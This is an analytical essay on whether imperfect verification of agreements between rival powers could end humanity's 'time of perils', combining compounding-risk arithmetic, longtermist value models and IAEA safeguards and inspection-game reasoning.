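# Residual Risk from Imperfect Verification and the End of the Time of Perils

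## The time of perils, verification and compounding risk

The time of perils is a limited period in which humanity faces a high risk of existential catastrophe, after which the risk is very low if humanity survives. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea matters most to longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future when making choices now. If the period is short, surviving it secures a very long future.

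One proposed way to end the time of perils is for rival powers to cooperate and verify that they are all keeping their agreements. No verification method is perfect, though, and a small chance of failure every year makes failure nearly certain over enough centuries. Whether verified cooperation could work depends on how small that yearly chance becomes and how it changes over time.

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined a progression that might occur on many worlds: life forms slowly, intelligence emerges, and science then gives a species the power to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought that the Earth had entered this stage within the last few generations. His examples suggest that people can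 be slow to notice the dangers they create. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but by his account nobody understood the global consequences of thermonuclear war until 1983. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. He expected that we had created other dangers we had not yet discovered.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to treat such dangers as a separate class. He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes the time of perils hypothesis, repeats the comparison in *High risk, low reward* and cites some of the estimates that make people think the danger is near. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the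 risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date.

### Why a fall in risk needs an explanation

High risk now does not imply low risk later. Thorstad points out that people usually think the present is dangerous because new technology has given us new powers of destruction. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall therefore needs to explain what will cause it to fall.

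Sagan's own candidate was wisdom. If we go on gathering "only power and not wisdom", Sagan wrote, we will surely destroy ourselves. Thorstad's complaint is that neither Sagan nor Ord, who takes up the thought, explains what becoming wise would consist in, why we should expect a great deal more of it, or how it would bring risk down steeply and soon. He grants that prejudice may recede and that people may get used to thinking about global risks. Those are moderate and familiar trends, however, and the hypothesis needs risk to fall many times over. (In Thorstad's model, the risk that remains afterwards largely fixes the value of surviving the perilous period.)

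This means that any proposed way of ending the time of perils needs a mechanism, and verified agreement between rivals at least has one. It doesn't prove that the time of perils never ends, because a forecast of permanently high risk needs a reason too.

### Rivals who cannot check each other

Suppose two states would both be better off if neither built some weapon, but State A cannot see into State B's laboratories. Let L be A's loss if it holds back while B builds in secret, and assume that building would prevent this loss. Let C be A's loss from building, including its share of the danger an arms race creates. If A puts the chance that B is cheating at p, holding back makes sense only while p × L is less than C. When national survival is at stake, L is so large that even slight suspicion can justify building. If L is 100 times C, for example, A should build once p passes 1%. B reasons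 the same way, and each knows that the other does, which raises both values of p. Both may therefore build even if neither wants the weapon for its own sake.

Cold War strategists called the crisis version of this problem "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Hudson Institute's *Some problems in the near future* explains the pressure to move first by observing that few people would want to be either executioner or victim, but most would rather be the executioner.

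Fear of this kind can also block the inspections that would relieve it. In a 1962 speech reported by The Harvard Crimson, the science publisher Gerard Piel disputed the claim that American nuclear superiority made everyone safer by ruling out a Soviet first strike. He said the claim could hold only if the Soviet Union also felt safer while facing an opponent who might be able to strike first. Instead, Moscow had ended the moratorium on nuclear testing, reversed the decline in its military spending and come to the Geneva disarmament talks more resistant than before to early inspection.

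A verification regime is the set of inspections, sensors, intelligence and procedures that the parties use to check compliance with an agreement. Good evidence that B is complying lowers p, and early warning that B is cheating lowers L because A can respond before the damage is done. B also has less to gain from cheating because it expects to get caught.

Verification does not require governments to become more public-spirited, which gives it an advantage over the general hope for a more united humanity. Thorstad argues that many nations already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so merging them into a single actor would multiply their constituencies, and the importance they attach to survival, by at most twenty. He thinks the time of perils hypothesis needs orders of magnitude more. But this limit on unification applies to how much governments care about survival. Verification changes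 what they have to fear from restraint, and it is limited by inspectors' errors.

### The terms, with a burglar alarm

Suppose a family owns an irreplaceable painting and protects it with an alarm that alerts the police. Burglars try to steal it once every five years on average. In one attempt out of twenty, the alarm fails or the police arrive too late, and the painting is lost for good.

The *attempt rate* is the number of serious covert violations that someone begins per year, here 0.2. The *miss rate* is the chance that the checkers do not detect a violation in time to stop it, here 5%. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance each year that the family loses the painting.

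That 1% is the *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe in a given year (or century), given survival until then. It is also a *residual hazard*, because it remains while the verification regime is working as designed, with the alarm on and the police answering. If the family stops paying for the alarm, the hazard jumps to 20%, but that is the end of the regime and needs a separate estimate. The *cumulative hazard* is the sum of the hazards over a stretch of time, so it is 0.3 for thirty years at 1%.

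A *false alarm* is a finding of violation against a party that complied. In the family's house, a cat walking past the sensor can cause one. After enough false alarms, the police respond more slowly or someone lowers the sensor's sensitivity, and either change raises the miss rate. False alarms between states can do more harm, because accusing an innocent party may end the agreement.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The family loses its painting in every missed burglary, but a state might complete a secret violation without a catastrophe following. The burglars' attempt rate is also a given in the example, whereas a government's willingness to cheat depends partly on how likely it thinks detection is.

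### How small yearly risks add up

Call the yearly hazard h. The painting survives the first year with probability 1 − h. If it does, it survives the second with probability 1 − h again, so the chance of lasting both years is (1 − h)². After T years the chance of survival is

S(T) = (1 − h)^T.

For small hazards there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − h equals −h − h²/2 − h³/3 and so on, and when h is small every term after the first is negligible. The logarithm of S(T) is then close to −hT, which gives

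S(T) ≈ e^(−hT).

At a 1% annual risk, the exact chance of surviving a century is 36.6%, and the approximation gives 36.8%. The approximation is less accurate for large risks. With a 50% annual risk, the chance of surviving one year is 50%, but the approximation gives 61%.

If the hazard changes from year to year, the chance of surviving through year T is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T). When each hazard is small, this is roughly e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the yearly hazards.

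| Constant yearly hazard | Survival over a century | Over a millennium | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The figure 37% recurs because it is e^(−1), the chance of survival whenever the cumulative hazard reaches one. If a constant hazard is cut tenfold, the cumulative hazard takes ten times as long to reach one, but it eventually does so for any constant hazard above zero.

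Ord's one-in-six risk, spread evenly over the eighty years from 2020 to 2100, comes to about 0.23% a year. If that annual risk lasted a thousand years, humanity would have about a 10% chance of surviving. Sagan wrote that as more time passes, increasingly improbable catastrophes must come to pass, because "the probabilities are cumulative".

### Snow's forecast

People argued publicly about this arithmetic long before longtermists took it up. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow forecast a nuclear disaster within ten years, though accounts differ about what he considered certain. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), he concluded that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". The political scientist John Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, reports a narrower claim, that several nuclear weapons would go off in that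 time. Snow's words as Piel quoted them fit Mueller's version better. Snow called it a statistical certainty that if enough states make enough of these weapons, "some of them are going to blow up". The Harvard Crimson's *Disarmament*, an editorial of January 1961, held that if the arms race went on, the question about nuclear war was "not if, but when".

The form of the reasoning is right, since many weapons in many hands create many chances for something to go wrong. But near-certain disaster within ten years requires a very high annual risk. If the annual risk h is constant, a 99% chance of disaster in a decade requires (1 − h)^10 = 0.01, so h is about 37%. A 90% chance requires an annual risk of about 21%.

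In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller cite Snow's prediction that twelve countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965. John F. Kennedy, campaigning in 1960, spoke of ten, fifteen or twenty countries having a nuclear capability by the next election. In 2022, only nine states had nuclear weapons. Mueller attributes the slow spread to the difficulty and expense of acquiring the weapons and the hostility that owning them provokes.

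No nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident in the sixty-six years since Snow spoke. At 37% a year, the chance of this would be less than one in ten trillion, so his number was wrong. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 51%, so the record doesn't count against the compounding formula itself. Mueller writes that either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks were overstated. If the annual risk were 1%, Snow would have overstated the danger nearly fortyfold and the record would require no extraordinary luck, but the odds of getting through a century would still be worse than even.

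The Strategist raises the better objection that human decisions are not independent of one another, unlike the repeated coin flips to which campaigners against nuclear weapons like to compare the yearly risk. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. This is a sound argument against assuming the same h every year, but it does not affect the product of yearly hazards, because each factor is already the chance of disaster given everything up to then, including any lesson that leaders took from the last crisis.

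We also can't assume that such lessons accumulate. Lewis Fry Richardson collected data on 315 wars after 1800, hoping to find trends that would help people avoid them. According to The Strategist's *On the eve of destruction?*, he found that wars break out essentially at random, roughly as they would if the hazard were constant. Most of these wars were far smaller than the one Snow feared, so the finding is weak evidence about nuclear war, but it is still a reason to ask for an argument when someone says that the hazard will fall.

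If the hazard does fall, its sum over all future years may be finite even if it never reaches zero. In a calculation by Richard Garwin, designer of the first hydrogen bomb, a shrinking yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to only 5% for all time. A verified agreement would then be a lasting exit, meaning a state in which the chance of never suffering the catastrophe stays above zero, or above a stated level over a stated horizon. A risk floor is a level below which the hazard does not fall however much verification improves. With a floor, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero, although humanity could still survive for a long but finite period if the floor were low enough. The question for any proposed verification regime is therefore whether the hazard falls to zero fast enough for its sum to stay finite, or settles at a constant.

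## How low the remaining risk must be

A verification regime with a risk floor can count as an exit from the time of perils by one standard and fail by another. One standard compares the expected value of the future with and without the agreement. Another requires a given probability of surviving to a given date, such as a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years. A third requires unbounded survival, meaning a chance above zero that the catastrophe never happens.

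### What a safer future is worth

Thorstad's argument in *High risk, low reward* starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of catastrophe, and that the catastrophe is always extinction, after which nothing of value happens. If we weight each century's value by the chance of surviving that long, the expected value of the future is

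V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. When r is small, V is close to v/r, because 1/r is the average number of centuries until the catastrophe.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk r by a fraction f but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, a total of v/r. The expected gain is therefore fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

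A lasting cut is worth more. If a measure lowers the risk by the fraction f in every century from now on, its value is (v/r) × f/(1 − f). A verification regime that permanently cut the risk per century from 20% to 2% would have f = 0.9 and be worth 45 centuries. That is a large gain, but it falls far short of the millions of years that longtermists usually have in mind.

Thorstad's Time of Perils model allows the risk to drop. It stays at r for N centuries and then falls to the post-peril risk r_l for good. Let V_SAFE be the value of a future that begins after the drop, so that V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is now worth

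fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE.

The term before the plus sign cannot exceed the value of one century, so any value beyond that must come from the second term, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. In that term, r × f is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period, and V_SAFE is what humanity gains by reaching the end of that period.

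Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% a century during the perilous period. Some of his results, in centuries of value, are:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The text of Thorstad's draft mistakenly gives 160 centuries for a two-century perilous period and a post-peril risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999, or about 16, which agrees with his table. A value of 160 would be correct for a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

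Across each row of the table, the value falls quickly as the perilous period gets longer. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect long and happy lives if they survive. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on getting through Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive Saturday, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

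According to Riley Harris's *Summary*, a short digest of Thorstad's paper, longtermists need the hypothesis that a perilous period of less than 50 centuries will be followed by a risk of less than 1% a century. Those limits are much too generous as a target. With a perilous period of 20 centuries and a later risk of 0.1% a century, both well inside the limits, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth less than half a century.

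Thorstad's table applies to someone who lowers the risk now and counts on safety arriving later. The designers of a verification regime are trying to create that safety, so a different calculation suits them. Suppose the risk would stay at 20% a century without an agreement, and the agreement takes effect a century from now. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until then, and the agreement replaces a future worth four centuries with one worth V_SAFE. The gain is therefore 0.8 × (V_SAFE − 4v), which is 76 centuries if the agreement leaves a risk of 1% a century, 796 if it leaves 0.1%, and 7,996 if it leaves 0.01%. By this calculation, the quality of verification matters enormously, even between levels of risk that all sound negligible.

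### Halving the risk when value grows

Future centuries may be worth more than ours, because they may have more people, with better lives. Thorstad considers two patterns of growth. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r². If it grows quadratically, so that the hundredth century is worth ten thousand times as much, the future is worth v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³.

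Reducing the remaining risk matters more if the value of each century grows over time. Suppose better inspections halve a constant risk from 1% to 0.5% a century. If every century has the same value, the value of the future roughly doubles, from 99 to 199 centuries' worth. If value grows linearly, it rises about fourfold, from 9,900 to 39,800. If value grows quadratically, it rises about eightfold, from 2 million to 16 million. Halving the risk doubles the time humanity can expect to last, and with growth the added centuries are the most valuable ones.

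*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, adds a formula for cubic growth, which people use to model expansion into space. Under cubic growth, halving a small risk multiplies the value of the future by about sixteen. The report also considers growth that levels off because the matter within our reach is limited. If value reaches its ceiling long before the catastrophe is likely, nearly all the centuries at stake are equally valuable, so halving the risk only doubles the value of the future.

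Longtermists have good reason to use the value standard, because expected value is why they care about the far future. The standard also counts partial progress. But it needs a benchmark, because a value of 99 centuries is high or low only by comparison, and the choice of benchmark matters a great deal.

### Tarsney's benchmark

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by p, which Tarsney deliberately sets very low, at 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney reasons that if everyone on Earth worked only on reducing existential risk for a thousand years, they could surely raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point, and $1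 million pays for about two trillionths of that labour.

The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether civilisation got through the first thousand years. Such an event could be a later catastrophe, or the rise of a new civilisation, on Earth or from elsewhere, that would have taken our place if we had died out. Tarsney assumes that these events occur at a constant yearly rate q, so the benefit lasts at least t years with probability e^(−qt).

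If humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit is roughly p × 6 billion ÷ q. This benefit equals the 10,000 years from public health when q is 0.000000012 a year, or about one in 800,000 a century. In Tarsney's other model, humans begin settling other stars a thousand years from now, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, apart from a slowdown once settlers leave the Milky Way. In this model, spending on existential risk has a greater expected benefit than public health if q is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century.

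The required rate thus differs by a factor of more than ten thousand depending on whether our descendants leave the Solar System. In the Earth-bound model, even perfect verification might not be enough, because no treaty between rival powers would change the yearly probability of another intelligent species evolving on Earth. Tarsney thinks this probability could exceed the threshold by itself.

Both thresholds also depend on the very low value of p. When Tarsney recalculates the Earth-bound case with p at one in ten billion and a Solar System that supports a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold rises to about 0.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nullifying event within a century is about 45%, and if most such events were catastrophes, the time of perils would not have ended. Tarsney's benchmark can help a donor choose between funding work on malaria and work on pandemics,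 but it can't show that the time of perils has ended, because an action can be an excellent use of money in a world that remains extremely dangerous.

### Surviving to a chosen date

A horizon standard avoids all questions about the value of future centuries. Someone chooses a length of time T and an acceptable chance of survival, and the formula from the burglar alarm does the rest. For a 90% chance of survival, e^(−hT) must be at least 0.9. Taking logarithms, hT can be at most 0.105, so the yearly hazard can be at most 0.105/T. The largest constant hazards that meet various standards, per century, are:

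| Horizon | 50% survival | 90% survival | 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 6.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million years | 0.007% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

The units here are easy to mix up. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the risk after the perilous period is 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century. That is a hundred times the 0.01% a century in Thorstad's table. A regime with Muñoz Morán's level of risk would just meet the 90% standard for a thousand years, and one with Thorstad's would just meet it for a hundred thousand.

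Long horizons can make huge reductions in risk sound small. Nick Bostrom argued that if the Earth can support ten million billion future lives over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) replies that this confuses the risk in each century with the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which is what Bostrom's figure refers to. By Thorstad's calculation, humanity would need to bring the risk in each century down to about 1.6 in a million to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. (The formula gives 1.8.) That is about a hundred thousand times lower than the estimates of 15 to 20% that many longtermists accept for this century.

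Survival depends sharply on the hazard. Surviving a billion years is almost impossible at a risk of 1.8 in a million per century, but 90% likely if the risk is 175 times lower. When a regime's hazard is near 1/T, a modest error in estimating it can change whether survival looks likely.

Thorstad also objects that hardly any of the cumulative risk is under our control. People alive now can do something about the dangers of this century and perhaps the next few, but very little about those a thousand centuries away. This seems right for treaties, since their inspectors need successors and their signatories may not exist in a few hundred years. It is a reason to judge an agreement over a fairly short period and leave later hazards to later generations, who will have to renew or replace the agreement.

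The weakness of a horizon standard is that someone has to choose the horizon. A constant hazard of 0.5% a century gives a 95% chance of surviving a thousand years and a 61% chance of surviving ten thousand, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either horizon. The choice is easier if people are waiting for a particular event, such as a technology that would remove the danger. Otherwise, the choice depends on how far ahead people are willing to take responsibility.

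### Surviving for ever

Unbounded survival, as a criterion, doesn't require choosing a date, and it distinguishes a danger that has passed from one that people have only postponed. It requires the cumulative hazard over all future time to be finite, so no constant hazard above zero satisfies it.

The standard gives odd results if we apply it alone. A future in which humanity faces a 90% risk this century and none afterwards meets the standard, because humanity has a 10% chance of surviving forever. A future with a constant risk of one in a million per century fails it, even though humanity has a 99% chance of surviving a million years. Under Thorstad's formula, the first future is even infinitely more valuable than the second, because the expected number of centuries is infinite once the risk is zero.

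Physical limits somewhat weaken this comparison. Tarsney assumes that the last stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years, and that the brightening Sun could make the Earth uninhabitable in about 500 million years. If humanity cannot survive past one of these dates, the standard of unbounded survival becomes a horizon standard with a very distant horizon. To have a 90% chance of lasting 500 million years, humanity would need a constant hazard below about one in 47 million per century.

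### The dispute over constant floors

Critics of these models object that a constant floor assumes the conclusion. Over a million years, Muñoz Morán's floor of 0.01% a year leaves a chance of survival of less than one in 10^43, though it looks harmless over a few thousand. Adopting it therefore means assuming that no technological civilisation can last a million years. It also implies that a civilisation which has already survived two million years has the same chance of surviving a third million. Most people would expect such a civilisation to have learned something about staying alive, or to have been safer all along than we thought.

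The value of the future is finite for the same reason. Muñoz Morán proves this for every pattern of value growth in the report, provided that risk settles at a level above zero. The proof would fail if value grew exponentially without a ceiling. The finite total follows from the floor on risk, so it is not a separate discovery about humanity's prospects.

Part of this objection is about the size of the floor. At a constant hazard of one in a billion a year, a civilisation would last a billion years on average, so a constant hazard doesn't by itself rule out a long life. The point about a civilisation that has survived two million years is mainly an objection to being certain of the hazard. Someone unsure whether the hazard was high or low would take long survival as evidence that it was low. Tarsney notes that this makes the effective rate fall over time even if the true rate never changes.

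The best defence of assuming a floor on the hazard is Thorstad's demand for a mechanism. A hazard that falls for ever needs a cause that keeps working for ever, through unforeseeable changes of government and technology. Thorstad grants that eliminating existential risk for all future time would have infinite value in his model, but he knows of no proposal that would achieve it.

Tarsney defends a constant rate on similar grounds. A hundred years ago, hardly anyone could have imagined the existential risks that worry us most today, so if the known risks decline, new ones may take their place. Tarsney also deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, to see whether the case for it survives them. That is a reasonable way to test an argument, but it gives us no reason to believe that the real hazard is constant, so treaty designers shouldn't read the constant rate as a forecast.

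The hazard could also rise again instead of staying constant. Muñoz Morán models a future with several "great filters", perilous periods separated by long stretches of low risk. With the report's default settings, adding a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk today by only about a quarter. But if filters kept arriving at regular intervals and each was as dangerous as the last, the chance of surviving for ever would be zero, even if the periods in between were completely safe.

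Thorstad, however, makes a concession that weakens the case for a permanent floor on risk. He cites the astronomer Milan Ćirković's argument that if nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare before a catastrophe in one star system reached another. Thorstad accepts that our very distant descendants may be safer for this reason. He denies only that it will help soon, since settlement on that scale will take many millennia. His objection is therefore compatible with a floor that lasts ten thousand years and then falls.

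Neither side has shown what the hazard will do over a million years. A constant floor is the more cautious assumption for judging a verification regime, because the regime's defenders are the ones claiming that the danger will end. The choice of assumption matters much less over a thousand years. A constant hazard of 0.1% a century gives a 99% chance of surviving that long, so a hazard that starts at the same level and falls can raise that chance by at most one percentage point.

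### Hazards that no inspector can remove

Some of the remaining risk has nothing to do with verification. Even if an agreement between rival powers eliminated every danger it covered, asteroids would still hit the Earth and volcanoes would still erupt. *High risk, low reward* quotes Ord's estimate that natural events carry an existential risk of one in 10,000 over the next century. That is a tiny part of his estimate of the total risk, one in six, but it could be most of the risk left after a successful agreement.

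If the natural risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving about 105,000 years and a 37% chance of surviving a million. Even perfect verification could not raise the chance of surviving a million years to 90%. By Thorstad's formula, such a future is worth at most 9,999 centuries, if each century is worth the same.

Other hazards also reduce the benefit of improving verification. Suppose an agreement leaves a risk of 0.1% a century from the weapons it covers, and better sensors would lower this to 0.01%. With no other hazards, the improvement would raise the value of the future from 999 to 9,999 centuries. If other hazards add a risk of 1% a century, the same sensors would raise it from about 90 to 98 centuries.

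In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies this reasoning to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of reducing the risk from engineered diseases. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut this risk by 1%, and one of their three models put the cost at between $18 and $50 for each year of human life saved. That calculation left out every other threat to humanity. When Thorstad includes a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because something else would probably kill many of the people the programme had saved. With a total risk of 1%, the cost stays between $18 and $50.

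We may be able to lower the natural part of the floor, but doing so could give inspectors more to monitor. Stopping a large asteroid would require technology for changing its course. Thorstad reports that Ord and other leading pessimists consider research on this technology a bad idea, because people would probably use it for mining and military purposes, and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Settling other planets would also reduce natural risk, because asteroids or volcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession.

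A horizon standard limits the total hazard from all sources over a period. A 90% chance of surviving a thousand years permits a cumulative hazard of 0.105. Natural risk accounts for 0.001 at Ord's estimate. Ord puts the risk from climate change at one in a thousand for the next century, which would add another 0.01 if that risk persisted and the agreement did nothing about it. That leaves about 0.094, or roughly one chance in 10,600 each year, for undetected violations, the collapse of the agreement and every danger that nobody has thought of yet.

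## Estimating the yearly risk that a verification regime leaves

For a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years, the yearly risk of catastrophe from all sources can be no higher than about 1 in 9,500. We can't find out whether a regime is that safe just by waiting, because one ten times as dangerous would probably still run for several centuries without a catastrophe. Any estimate has to rely on more frequent events, such as attempts to cheat, inspections that find nothing and accusations that turn out to be false.

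For the family with the painting, it was enough to multiply the attempt rate by the miss rate. States need a longer formula, because a secret violation may succeed without causing a catastrophe, and a false accusation may cause one without any violation. The residual hazard is

h = a × m × c + f × e + u,

where

- a is the attempt rate per year
- m is the miss rate
- c is the chance that a missed violation ends in existential catastrophe
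- f is the number of serious false alarms per year
- e is the chance that a serious false alarm escalates into a catastrophe
- u is the yearly risk from dangers that the agreement's rules do not cover.

This h applies only while the regime works as designed. To include the end of the agreement, let k be the yearly chance that it collapses, and w the chance that a catastrophe follows before anything replaces it. The total hazard is then about h + k × w. If k is 1% and w is 2%, collapse alone adds 0.02% a year, almost twice what the thousand-year standard allows. A 1% chance of collapse isn't especially pessimistic. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War that required verification, and the parties have abandoned one of them, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

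### Where a 90% detection probability comes from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it has published numerical goals for these checks. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives 90% as a "high" detection probability and 20% as a "low" one, and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. Planners choose one of these figures beforehand to decide how much inspectors should check, so 90% is a target, not a measured success rate.

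The link between the target and the work is a sampling formula. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty at least four. If inspectors open n containers at random, the theft escapes them only if all four empty ones are among those they leave shut, and the chance of this is about (1 − n/100)⁴. Setting that equal to the miss rate they are willing to accept, and solving for n, gives the formula that the IAEA uses:

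n = N(1 − m^(1/D)).

Here N is the number of containers in the store, and D is the smallest number that a state would have to tamper with. The inspectors round n, the number of containers they open, up to a whole number. With N = 100 and D = 4, they need to open 6 containers for a 20% chance of detection, 16 for 50%, 44 for 90% and 69 for 99%. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of missing the tampering tenfold, and requires opening about 57% more containers.

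The inspectors' work grows much faster if a state can get everything it needs from a single item. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes such a case in European stores of spent reactor fuel, where each sealed cask holds more than a significant quantity of plutonium, so a cheater needs to break only one seal. In a store with 100 casks, inspectors must check 90 seals for a 90% chance of finding the broken one. At five minutes a seal, that takes seven and a half hours, but on a one-day visit they may have only two or three hours. In three hours they can check 36 seals, which gives a 36% chance of detection.

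Even a large enough sample may not achieve the target, because inspectors can fail to recognise tampering when they see it. If they recognise a broken seal four times out of five, checking 90 seals gives a 72% chance of detection.

The bigger limitation is that inspectors can sample only what a state has declared. Baker reports that the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. A government that decides to cheat will look for the route least likely to be detected, so m should be at or near the miss rate for that route. Suppose inspectors would miss 10% of diversions from declared stores and 60% of secret plants. A well-informed cheater would build a secret plant, so m should be 60% rather than the average of 35%.

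### The race between detection and breakout

A violation that inspectors discover too late counts as a miss. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn diverted plutonium metal into the metal parts of a bomb, 1 to 3 months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it starts with low-enriched uranium. These estimates apply to a state that has already built and tested everything else, and they exclude transport and final assembly.

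In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated material usable in a weapon, three months for irradiated material usable in a weapon, and a year for material that needed further enrichment or similar processing. A one-month goal is too slow for plutonium metal if the state has prepared everything in advance.

The breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until it can no longer be undone. Even if detection takes 2 years on average and breakout takes 10, these averages do not determine the miss rate.

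Suppose first that both times follow an exponential distribution. This means that detection is equally likely in every month in which it has not happened yet, and likewise for breakout. Detection then occurs at a rate of 1/2 a year and breakout at a rate of 1/10. The chance that breakout comes first is its share of the combined rate:

m = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/2) = 1/6, or about 17%.

Now suppose that breakout always takes exactly 10 years. Inspectors miss the violation only if 10 years pass without detection, so m = e^(−10/2), or about 0.7%. The miss rate is 25 times lower, although the average times to breakout and detection are unchanged.

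The difference comes from quick breakouts. Under the exponential distribution, 18% of projects finish within two years, before a typical detection. Other distributions with the same average can be even worse. If half the projects take 2 years and half take 18, the average is still 10 years and the miss rate is 18%, almost all of it from the fast projects. Someone estimating m should therefore spend more effort on the shortest plausible breakout than on the average one. A state with a large civilian programme, trained staff and a finished design could be far quicker than the average.

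Faster detection also reduces the miss rate by a much larger factor when breakout is reliably slow. Cutting the average detection time from 2 years to 1 lowers the miss rate from 17% to 9% in the exponential case. If breakout always takes 10 years, the same improvement lowers it from 0.7% to 0.005%.

The parties also need time to stop a violation after they detect it. If diplomacy and sanctions take three years, the miss rate rises from 0.7% to 3% with a fixed breakout time, and from 17% to 38% with an exponentially distributed one.

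A cheater can also choose when to start. Avenhaus and Krieger model a store that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year, with up to three shorter visits at quarterly intervals before that. If the inspectors make one short visit on a secret date and always find any violation that exists by then, a cheater who chooses the best moment to start still goes undetected for about five and a half months on average. With two short visits, the average is four months. Such averages suit what Avenhaus and Krieger call "playing for time", where every month of delay is somewhat bad. In "critical time" problems, the inspectors lose if they miss a deadline. Existential risk is mostly a critical time problem, and an average of four months isn't good enough when a state can convert spent fuel in three months.

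### Why some cheating remains

Since the early 1960s, game theorists have studied how the attempt rate depends on the miss rate, in models called inspection games.

The mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus gives a very simple one. In the version that Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with, there are no false alarms. A state gains G from a violation that inspectors miss, loses P if they detect it, and gets nothing if it complies. Cheating pays on average only if m × G is greater than (1 − m) × P, so the state complies whenever

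m < P / (P + G).

With a miss rate of 10%, the state complies unless its gain from success, G, is more than nine times its loss from punishment, P. With a miss rate of 50%, it complies only if P is greater than G. G and P differ between states and change with their governments, so better detection deters some potential cheaters but not others. Over many states and decades, the attempt rate should fall gradually as detection improves.

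Baker notes that weak verification also revives the fear that a rival will cheat first. As a regime becomes less reliable, it therefore faces more attempts to cheat and stops a smaller share of them.

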